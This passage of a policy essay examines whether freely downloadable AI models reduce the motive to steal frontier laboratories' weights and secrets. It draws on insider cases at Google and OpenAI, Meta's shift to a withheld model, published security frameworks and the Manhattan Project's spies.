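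Advocates might also argue that open rivals push laboratories to release sooner, which shortens the time a model is unavailable to everyone else. If the developer in the example released its model at month 3 and a free model of equal ability followed four months later, the thief would gain five months instead of eight. *AI 2027* includes this effect, since OpenBrain releases Agent-1 after rivals match Agent-0, but the release does not protect Agent-2. A laboratory that keeps training will usually have a newer, unreleased model.

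The dates in 2026 offer little support for this argument. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, four days before Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 and more than a month before K3 appeared. Anthropic might have anticipated strong open models, but in April it said it was waiting because it needed better safeguards before it could sell models of this class widely.

Open rivals could also have the opposite effect and lead laboratories to withhold more. If competitors can distil a released model and give the result away, its developer has less time to earn money from it and more reason to keep the next one private. According to ChatAI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Restricted Mythos 5 Model* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards reroute some requests related to distillation, which is slight evidence of this pressure. Anthropic still put the model on general sale, so the fear of copying limited what customers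 could do with it but did not keep it off the market.

Anthropic's stated reason for restricting Mythos Preview was the danger of hacking, not competition from open models. But Anthropic also wrote that it "will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people who would not use them safely, and it wanted defenders to start work before then. Open-weight releases are one way for such capabilities to spread, so the prospect of open rivals may have helped persuade the company to give selected defenders early access, but it does not explain why everyone else had to wait.

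A better test would be to track the time between a model's first internal use and its general sale. As open models improve, this interval should lengthen if competition from them leads laboratories to withhold more, and shrink if it forces earlier releases. Anthropic has published the date its staff began using Mythos Preview, but a single interval of fifteen weeks cannot show a trend. Other laboratories would also have to publish these dates, which would help spies estimate how long each new model is likely to remain private.

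## What insiders were accused of seeking at Google and OpenAI

American prosecutors have charged engineers from Google and OpenAI in separate cases, but have not alleged a theft of model weights in either. In September 2026 a judge sent Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, to prison for stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. He is appealing against his conviction. In October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, over a recorder hidden in a conference room. He has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial.

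### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres. He uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. Prosecutors said he disguised the copying by pasting material into Apple Notes and converting the notes to PDFs, according to ABC News' 2024 report *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*.

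The files described the Tensor Processing Units that Google designs for AI work, its systems built from graphics processors, and a custom network card. They also covered the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine for training large models. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

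Within weeks of the first uploads, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which Zhisuan cited its experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Zhisuan would then adapt the result to Chinese conditions. Later in 2023 Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed programme that recruits technology talent. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither company, and that an intern scanned his badge to make him appear to be at the office while he was promoting Zhisuan in China.

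In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that intent or knowledge during the period of the uploads. Ding applied to the talent programme months after that period, which may be why his application was not enough to sustain the convictions. The trade-secret convictions stand, but it is no longer accurate to call Ding a convicted spy.

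On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. He considered the guideline range of zero to six months too lenient for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, counted five entities.

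The part of the case that still stands is commercial theft. Ding seems to have wanted to build a company faster and more cheaply than he could have honestly, though his lawyers argued that nobody had shown any commercial use of the files. They also said that many of Google's employees and contractors could open much of the material, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury still found that he had stolen trade secrets, but wide access helps explain how one engineer could collect so much.

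Ding's prison sentence also gives a rough idea of L, the loss a thief suffers if caught. Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years. A founder who expects to build a large company from the stolen files might risk a year in prison, though Ding also lost his career in the United States and probably much of his access to foreign business partners.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the conference room

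OpenAI hired Alfozan, a Saudi national and US permanent resident, in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, its staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The recorder was a hobbyist's circuit board with a microphone and a camera sensor, which sells for $24 on Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026).

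Prosecutors allege that Alfozan had asked an internal tool about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and "leadership and exec" locations. They also allege that someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a device that records continuously, listen live and encrypt a memory card. On 5 October he went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff found a second, similar recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building, according to the complaint as reported in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026).

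Prosecutors say Alfozan also searched for information about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company, and opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" (UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*). Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times, adds that he asked about ministry officials' 9 September visit to OpenAI and was in contact with the minister.

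Alfozan also exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to come home and join a new AI initiative. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, he agreed but said he would not leave until his OpenAI shares vested. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket.

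Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The indictment of 27 October does not accuse him of stealing trade secrets or of economic espionage, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* pointed out. His lawyer, William Pernik, made the same point after the arrest. Pernik also called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said that Alfozan had booked the flight beforehand. The defence has since described Alfozan as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, and denies that he was stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia.

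The evidence that he had made recordings grew stronger in November, but little emerged to support the espionage theory. Midway through the month, prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 23 November they reported finding hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of OpenAI meetings from September. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reported that he appeared to have sorted the files by date, renamed them by subject and kept AI-generated transcripts of some. His phone held a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company.

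The next day Judge Alex Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that Tse saw "no spy story" in the case at that point. At the same hearing a prosecutor said that investigators had certainly found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

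If the files are what prosecutors describe, it is hard to believe Alfozan was only testing a gadget. His purpose is much less clear, and in October prosecutors left open whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both (The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). The contact with the royal is consistent with any of these. Saudi Arabia openly recruits its engineers abroad, and he had spoken on a podcast about wanting to return one day. An engineer who expected to work in the Saudi AI industry would have personal reasons to find out what OpenAI was discussing with Humain. A government preparing to negotiate with OpenAI would also want to know.

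### Whether an open release would have made the material worthless

The table lists what each man took or is accused of seeking. Alfozan's entry relies partly on the prosecutors' account of what executives usually discussed in the room, because no transcript is public.

| Item | Case | Would a near-frontier open-weight release replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Designs of AI chips, servers and network cards | Ding | No |
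| Software that runs thousands of chips as one machine | Ding | A small part at most, if the developer also publishes training software |
| Proprietary research | Alfozan | Only methods that the release explains |
| OpenAI's technical progress and capabilities | Alfozan | Only for abilities that the free model also has |
| Product plans and partnership terms | Alfozan | No |
| Meetings with governments | Alfozan | No |

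The software row is the least certain for Ding. Moonshot published some of its training software with Kimi K3, and a start-up like Zhisuan could learn something from it. But Ding's files concerned the software of a particular supercomputer built around Google's own hardware, so someone who wanted to copy that machine would still have needed them.

An open release might even make such files more valuable. Training a model like K3 further, or serving it to many customers, takes a large cluster of processors, so anyone who knows how to run such a cluster cheaply can do more with a free model than a competitor who does not. Zhisuan planned to build computing systems for AI developers, and free models give more developers a reason to want them. No evidence suggests that this demand influenced Ding, but the reasoning is the same as in the DeepSeek case, where a published method made unpublished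 refinements useful to more people.

For the research row, the effect of an open release depends largely on what the executives discussed. If they had discussed a training method that another developer had already published, a competitor would have learned from the recording only that OpenAI used it too. If they had discussed why an unpublished method failed, no open release would have helped a competitor learn the reason. A recording of executives describing an unreleased model's abilities would also keep its value, because K3 shows only what K3 can do.

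Open releases don't include business plans, but they could indirectly affect the value of those plans. A buyer with a good free model can more easily do without OpenAI, so secretly knowing the lowest price OpenAI would accept might be worth less. But the buyer would still want to know what OpenAI had promised to others.

An earlier Saudi case involved even less technical material. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, received 42 months in prison after a jury found him guilty in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users associated with critics of the kingdom. AI companies also hold private information about their users, which a government trying to identify its critics could not get from any model's weights. OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly took customer data, source code or weights.

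### Why insiders may take something less valuable

What an insider seeks depends on the chance of success as well as on the value of the material, so these cases don't show that insiders value plans and designs more than weights. Ding worked on data-centre software, and he took documents about data centres. Alfozan was not authorised to enter the executive conference room, but he would have needed only a cheap recorder and a few minutes alone there to capture what people said in it.

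Suppose an employee could sell a model's weights for $100 million but has only a one-in-fifty chance of getting them out of the company. The attempt is worth $2 million on average. Recordings of executives would sell for $5 million, but the chance of success is four in five, so that attempt is worth $4 million on average. If the costs and penalties are the same, the employee makes the recordings.

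Now suppose that a free model cuts the value of the weights to $10 million. The employee still makes the recordings, and investigators find the same evidence they would have found without the free model. The figures are invented, but they show that an open release can greatly reduce the value of stealing weights without changing the behaviour of insiders who were never likely to get them.

Employees who change jobs may also take secrets with them. Wells, Woo and Bobrowsky reported in a Wall Street Journal article, republished by Mint in October, that OpenAI and Apple were in litigation over claims that poached employees had taken confidential files. Elon Musk's xAI made a similar claim against an engineer who left for OpenAI. These are accusations by competitors, and the article mentions no foreign government. A company that wants a rival's plans or methods has the same reason to hire people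 who might bring them, whether or not a good free model exists.

### The public record of stolen weights

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, and none from a frontier laboratory appears to have been reported in the following eleven months. The intrusion into Claude Mythos Preview and the alleged distillation campaigns gave outsiders the models' answers but not their weights.

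The lack of publicly confirmed thefts does little to show that free models remove the motive for theft, because there were none before near-frontier models were free either. The best closed weights should have been especially attractive to thieves in the sixteen months between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, yet no confirmed theft of them has become public. The leaks that RAND counted did not look like the work of spies.

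No thefts are known from either period, so there is no decline that open releases could explain. The lack of known thefts could be due to good security, a shortage of thieves with enough computing power to run what they stole, or thefts that nobody has noticed or announced.

### Who gets caught

A state that steals weights has strong reason to keep quiet, because a victim that learned of the theft would tighten its security and might retaliate. The victim may keep quiet too, to avoid alarming customers or revealing how it detected the theft. RAND's interviewees described the same silence about state attacks in general.

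Uneven detection can therefore make some targets look more popular than they are. Suppose 20 insiders copy documents and 20 state hackers copy weights. If companies detect and report half of the document thefts and a twentieth of the weight thefts, the public learns of ten document thefts and one weight theft. Documents then seem ten times as popular a target, although thieves took both equally often.

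Even the known cases took time to detect. According to the 2024 indictment, Google learned of Ding's uploads in December 2023, nineteen months after they began. OpenAI's staff found the recorder two days after they think someone installed it, but prosecutors say Alfozan's recordings run through September. If both dates are right, most of the recordings came from an earlier installation or another device, and weeks passed before anyone noticed.

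Some security consultants conclude that many more insiders are at work. Randy Watt, whose firm sells threat assessments, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." He may be right that most go uncaught, but he gave no data for the ratio. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all warn their employees about spies, and OpenAI's training includes a scenario in which a friendly parent at a playground turns out to be a spy. These warnings show what the companies fear, which may not match what spies do.

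### The timing of the two cases

Ding's case is weaker evidence about the effect of open models than the date of his conviction suggests. A jury convicted him in 2026, when anyone could download a strong model, but he uploaded the files in 2022 and 2023. Although open-weight models existed by then, he stopped more than a year before Llama 3.1 was released, so he chose his target before there was a near-frontier open model that might have changed his mind.

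Alfozan's alleged recordings date from September 2026, two months after Moonshot published K3's weights. If the allegations are true, somebody still wanted a closed laboratory's secrets when a model close to the best was freely available. That would show only that open releases do not end all interest in such secrets, which few people would dispute. The case counts as persistent spying in the stricter sense only if Alfozan meant to pass on what he recorded, and prosecutors have not charged him with that.

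A single known case cannot show how many people would have tried something similar if K3 had stayed private. Suppose ten insiders would have tried that autumn, K3's release made four of them lose interest, and companies caught one of the other six. The public would know of one case, just as it would if the release had changed nobody's mind and companies had caught one of the ten.

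## Meta from 2023 to 2026: whether a habit of open release weakens security

Google keeps its best models closed, yet Linwei Ding copied its confidential files for almost a year. A developer used to publishing its models might be even easier to steal from. If so, open release would encourage some spying by making theft easier, even though it also lowers the value of some stolen material.

The argument is that a developer that plans to publish a model next month loses little if the weights leak early, so it has little reason to spend money guarding them. If it later trains a stronger model and decides to withhold it, it suddenly has much more to lose from a theft. Security takes longer to improve, because the developer has to replace old systems and take away access that employees are used to having.

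The table illustrates this with invented figures. Each total is the yearly cost of security plus the average yearly loss from theft.

| Security | Yearly cost | Chance of theft in a year | Total if a theft costs $5 million (model soon to be published) | Total if a theft costs $500 million (model withheld) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Nothing | 50% | $2.5 million | $250 million |
| Moderate | $10 million | 20% | $11 million | $110 million |
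| Strong | $50 million | 5% | About $50 million | $75 million |

Light security is reasonable for a developer that publishes everything, because it is the cheapest choice. But if the developer decides to stop publishing and is slow to strengthen its security, its expected cost during the delay is $250 million a year instead of $75 million. The delay also benefits spies. If the table's percentages are the chances that a single $10 million operation succeeds, and failure carries no penalty, the weights need to be worth only $20 million to justify an attempt against light security, compared with $200 million against strong security.

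The argument leaves out what a developer has to guard besides weights. Meta holds private data on billions of people, and any open-weight developer has unpublished methods and business plans. A company that protects those well already has many of the systems and people it would need to protect a withheld model.

### From a leaked LLaMA to a closed Muse Spark

If a habit of open release weakens security, Meta's record should show it, because the company went from publishing its best models to withholding one. Meta launched its first LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. In early March, someone posted them online for anyone to download. RAND counted two permanent leaks, this one and another involving Mistral, which is also an open-weight developer.

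Both leaks came from such companies, but they support the argument less than they appear to, because the weights apparently escaped through outsiders who had received a copy, not through a break-in. Stronger defences around Meta's own computers would not have protected a copy on someone else's. The leaks point to a different risk, that developers with a relaxed attitude to publication may hand out more copies. The LLaMA leak also happened before Meta began letting anyone download its best language models, so that habit cannot have caused it. Meta had been publishing AI research and smaller models for years, though, and that older habit might have contributed.

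Meta then released a series of Llama models openly, up to Llama 4 in 2025. In July of that year, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, because superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns". He had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a large change in capabilities might make open release unsafe (Nolan 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). He was worried about what people might do with a published model, not about theft. Still, the July 2025 warning came eight months before Meta withheld a flagship model, so the company had some time to prepare.

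That model was Muse Spark, which Meta launched in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that people could use it mainly through Meta's own products and could not download the weights. In July Meta began selling outside developers access to an updated version, Muse Spark 1.1. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a family of small models distilled from Muse Spark. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model.

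Meta's plans for its best model thus changed direction twice in little more than a year. An engineer who worked on the Muse models throughout 2026 would have handled one set of weights that Meta meant to keep and another that it meant to release. Security is harder in this situation than under consistent openness or consistent secrecy, because the right level of protection depends on a decision that may change.

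The theft of Muse Spark may have been a smaller loss than the argument implies, and a spy service that wanted a model for hacking would have had better targets than Meta. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model as competitive with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on most measures. But it solved only 65 per cent of the challenges in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, while Opus 4.6 solved 93 per cent of a nearly identical set. Muse Spark 1.1 reached 93 per cent on Cybench but remained well behind GPT-5.5 on harder hacking tests.

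It is also unclear how much of Meta's earlier practice carried over. The Muse models come from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new organisation within the company, which may have built its own systems with tighter access or taken over the ones Meta used for Llama. The second half of the argument depends on which it did, and no public information shows this.

### What Meta promises about its weights

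RAND's 2024 report provides a scale for judging such promises. It matches its five classes of attacker with five security levels, each of which describes the attackers that a system can probably stop:

1. SL1 stops amateurs.
2. SL2 stops skilled hackers who look for easy opportunities.
3. SL3 stops crime syndicates and insiders.
4. SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading cyber powers.
5. SL5 stops most of the operations to which those powers give top priority.

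Later work has adopted this scale. In 2026 RAND published five matching levels for algorithmic secrets, intended to describe protection rather than set requirements. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker used the original levels to discuss how to protect data centres. The speaker said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though this is becoming less common. The talk left out published models, which the speaker called "a whole other situation". That division is sensible, but it omits a developer that publishes one model and withholds the next.

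SL1 or SL2 might be enough for weights that anyone will soon be able to download, while a withheld model that states want would need SL4 or SL5. If the argument is right, a developer will take a long time to move from the lower levels to the higher ones.

Meta's promises are in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its policy on catastrophic risks. The company announced it alongside Muse Spark in Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The policy replaced Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, which followed from safety commitments that Meta had signed in May 2024. It sets no target on RAND's scale. Meta instead sorts models by how much they could contribute to a catastrophe before it adds safeguards, and ties security to the result:

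| Meta's risk level | Promised security for the weights |
|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Measures that "depend on the deployment strategy" |
| High | Heightened access controls and protection against theft and tampering |
| Critical | Heightened access controls overseen by named executives, as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable" |

Meta also promises baseline protection against insiders and outsiders for every frontier model it releases under the policy, but does not specify the controls.

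The rule for the lowest risk level is close to the first half of the argument, because it lets Meta guard a model less closely if it plans to publish it. This is reasonable as long as the plan doesn't change. The policy also bases security on how dangerous a model is, not on its commercial value. A model that would save a competitor a year of research but could not help anyone build a weapon might therefore remain at the lowest level, though Meta may well protect it for business reasons.

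Meta says that, at the critical level, tight limits on who can reach the weights are incompatible with active development, because the wider team needs to work with the model. Taking access away from employees slows research, so every frontier laboratory has a reason to delay such limits, whatever it has published before.

Meta judged that Muse Spark reached the high level for chemical and biological risks before safeguards, so the promise of heightened controls should have applied to it from the start. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) adds that the company could not rule out the same level for hacking. The report describes security in two general sentences, which mention a "multi-pronged, lifecycle-driven framework" and refer readers to the earlier Muse Spark report. Meta has good reason not to publish details that would help an attacker, but outsiders can't tell from this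 description whether the weights are at SL2 or SL4.

The planned release of Muse Spark 1.2 could test this argument, which depends on a company withholding weights that its staff had expected to release. Some of the safeguards on version 1.1 run on Meta's servers and would not come with downloaded weights. If version 1.2 is at least as capable as 1.1, Meta will have to show that other safeguards are enough before it publishes the weights. If it cannot, its own policy would require it to withhold them.

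### How outsiders grade the developers

The latest independent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. The table gives the results for seven of the companies, on a scale where A is 4.0 and F is 0.

| Developer | Weights of its best model, mid-2026 | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
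|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | C+ (2.66) | B− |
| OpenAI | Closed | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | Closed | D+ (1.32) | C− |
| Z.ai | Open | D− (0.88) | D− |
| xAI | Closed | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | Open | F (0.47) | F |

The three top-scoring developers keep their models closed, and both developers with open flagships did badly. But the index does not measure the security of weights, and none of its 37 indicators is named for it. One indicator covers protecting safeguards against fine-tuning (further training that can remove them), which is much harder for a company that lets anyone download and retrain its model. A developer may therefore get a lower grade for being open, however well it guards its unreleased models. xAI's failing grade also shows that closed weights do not guarantee a good one.

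Meta's score in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* rose from 1.10 in December 2025 to 1.32 in July 2026, while DeepSeek's fell from 1.02 to 0.47. Meta withheld Muse Spark between the two editions, but it also published its new policy, which the institute credited with giving more detail on how Meta identifies risks. This added documentation could account for the entire rise.

Written commitments are a weak guide to what companies do. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most such measures are voluntary. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. The four still differ in how they would enforce their rules. Anthropic has committed to outside audits, while the institute urged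 Meta to set up a way to audit its framework. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisory group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind, besides the executives, could stop a release. We can't tell from these differences in governance how hard it would be to copy a company's weights.

Z.ai and DeepSeek had published no safety frameworks of their own by July. In November, staff of Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI set out guidance for open-weight developers in general. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.ai's service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

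Staged release weakens the assumption that an early leak does an open developer little harm. If the weights of GLM-5.3 had leaked during the first stage, people could have misused them before Z.ai had finished checking the model for dangers. Tse and colleagues also recommend suspending release altogether if a model crosses certain danger thresholds. A developer that follows this advice must be ready to guard any model for as long as necessary, even one it hopes to publish. But the damage from an early leak would fall mostly on the public, so it might not persuade a company to spend much more on security.

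### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI, a closed laboratory, apparently did not guard its secrets well, which suggests that openness is not the main cause of weak security. In a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express after the discovery of the recording device, five people familiar with the company said that employees had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They took these concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

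The sources described several weaknesses. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three people added that the company did not regularly check its internal tools for security problems, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models, even though employees often modified them.

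Outsiders got into OpenAI's systems at least twice. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which suggests that staff discussed such details where every colleague could read them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then still a researcher at OpenAI, afterwards gave some board members a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. According to the firm, they then reached OpenAI's internal systems, including its shared code repository.

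OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains no model weights. It added that it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, and pointed to its security chief, Dane Stuckey, who joined in October 2024. It thanked Hacktron's researchers and took steps to prevent similar attacks. In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure. OpenAI has since announced another internal "security sprint".

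The reply is a reasonable defence on weights, and nobody in the story claimed that anyone had stolen any. It is less reassuring about algorithmic secrets, some of which an intruder might have found in the shared code or on Slack. The critics are anonymous and may have grievances, but the two intrusions support part of what they said.

Haste would explain this record even without a habit of open release. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security" in such close competition. A laboratory can also be slow to correct weak security even when it sells access to its models and has a great deal to lose. At OpenAI, nearly four years passed between the first reported warnings and the transfer of engineers in August 2026. If Meta turned out to have taken as long to protect Muse Spark, its open releases would not necessarily be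 the reason.

However, OpenAI is not a clean comparison. It published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, and Reuters reported that both it and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas. Sharing research freely among colleagues is separate from releasing weights to the public, and a company can do either one alone. If both practices come from the academic roots of AI research, publishing weights may be a sign of habits that weaken security without being their cause.

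Anthropic, which keeps its frontier weights closed, may have a similar weakness. In late October the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked the company and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said only that the data accessed included some business contact information and basic user account records.

### Separating habit from money, age and haste

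The argument is plausible but unproven. Its first half follows from ordinary incentives, and Meta's policy allows for the behaviour it predicts. No public evidence supports its second half, that weak protection persists after a developer starts to withhold models. Too few developers have made that change to show a pattern, and outsiders cannot inspect their security.

Open and closed developers also differ in other ways that could affect their security. DeepSeek and Z.ai have far less money than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they might have weaker security even if they published nothing. Older companies have also had longer to build up a security department. Meta and Google are therefore the most useful pair to compare. Both are large, rich and more than twenty years old, and both had to protect user data long before they trained language models, but Meta published its best models for several years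 and Google did not.

A fair test would have the same team of professional attackers try to access unreleased weights at many developers, with the developers' permission and the same budget for each. The table shows two invented results that the test might produce, given as the share of attempts that succeed.

| Type of developer | If habit and money both matter | If only money matters |
|---|---|---|
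| Rich, keeps models closed | 10% | 10% |
| Rich, used to publishing | 30% | 10% |
| Poor, keeps models closed | 50% | 50% |
| Poor, used to publishing | 70% | 50% |

In either case, comparing Google with DeepSeek would show a large gap in security and seem to confirm that openness weakens it. Only a comparison of developers with similar resources can distinguish the two cases. It would also need to control for haste, perhaps by comparing companies that release new models equally often.

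A comparison within one company would avoid most of these problems. Meta had both open and closed models in 2026, so money, age and competitive pressure were much the same for each. An auditor with access to its records could count how many employees could copy the weights of Muse Glimmer before its release and how many could copy those of Muse Spark. If far fewer could copy Muse Spark from the beginning, Meta adjusted quickly and its habit of open release did little harm. If the numbers were similar and fell only slowly after April, that would be the first direct evidence that the habit weakens security. The auditor would also have to examine a company that has always kept its models closed, because the OpenAI accounts suggest that access can remain too broad at such companies too.

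## The atomic bomb comparison: whether fewer secrets mean less racing and spying

In March 2024, Vinod Khosla asked Marc Andreessen whether he would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. Khosla was thinking of China. Confino reported that Khosla considered AI more important than the bomb and described a "tech economic war" that the United States had to win. Andreessen used the comparison to criticise the laboratories' security, then rejected it because "AI isn't nukes, it's math".

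The Manhattan Project had the vetting and armed guards that Andreessen said were missing in 2024, and Soviet spies still got its most important designs. Two senior government science administrators warned during the war that secrecy would cause a race. The government published an official account of the project within days of using the bomb.

### What the spies took and how much time it saved

Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's employees, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Having two sources reassured the Soviet programme's leaders that the FBI had not planted the design. This mattered to them because they had reason to expect execution if their first test failed. They successfully tested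 a copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test.

The design also helped the Soviet Union get around a shortage. The Western allies had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore, and the poorer Soviet ore would have made a simpler uranium bomb slow and expensive to build. But the Soviet ore was good enough for producing plutonium, and the stolen design showed how to build a plutonium bomb. A stolen training method that needs fewer chips could similarly help an AI developer subject to American export controls.

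Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. David Holloway's informed guess, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, was two to three years. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, left open whether spying saved any time, since Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, but he thought it saved them much uncertainty. Wellerstein (2013), in *Shurcliff on Secrecy*, concluded that information was not the main factor in when the Soviet Union got the bomb, because turning even detailed designs into a weapon took tremendous effort.

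Even a small amount of time saved by spying may have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the United States from intervening. A two-year delay in the Soviet bomb might have postponed or prevented the Korean War.

Most of the spies were motivated by ideology rather than money. One of the two most important, the physicist Ted Hall, offered his services to the Soviet Union at 19. The reasons he gave, both then and half a century later, concerned the balance of power between states. Someone with his motives might have seen less need to spy if the United States had shared its knowledge. But Hall also wanted the Soviet Union to keep up with American experiments and construction, and an exchange of basic science would not have covered those.

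### The proposal to share the science

On 19 September 1944 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, urged the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, to plan for disclosure. They wrote that some information about the bomb would have to be made public because a free country could not keep the secret long, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme. They did not know that the day before, President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill had rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb with a view to an international agreement on its control and use. Churchill later sent Stimson a copy of what he and Roosevelt had agreed, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

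Bush learned of Roosevelt's thinking within days and was appalled. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he wrote that if Britain and America kept the subject to themselves, Russia might make "extraordinary efforts" to establish its own position in secret, which could lead to a clash in perhaps 20 years. He saw much less danger of a secret race if all countries fully shared their scientific knowledge.

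On 30 September Bush and Conant set out the argument in a memorandum to Stimson. It also covered the possibility of hydrogen bombs, according to Burr's document collection *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005), so the bomb that the United States was about to build might not be the most powerful one for long. They called the free interchange of scientific information "a great step forward in removing some of the dangers to civilization" (quoted in Turchetti 2020, *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War*).

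According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, they wanted an international organisation to oversee the exchange, with unimpeded access to every atomic laboratory, industrial plant and military facility in the world. *Biological Warfare Vannevar Bush's Entering Wedge* (2012) describes how they also worked openly on rules for biological weapons, secretly intending them as a trial for rules on the bomb.

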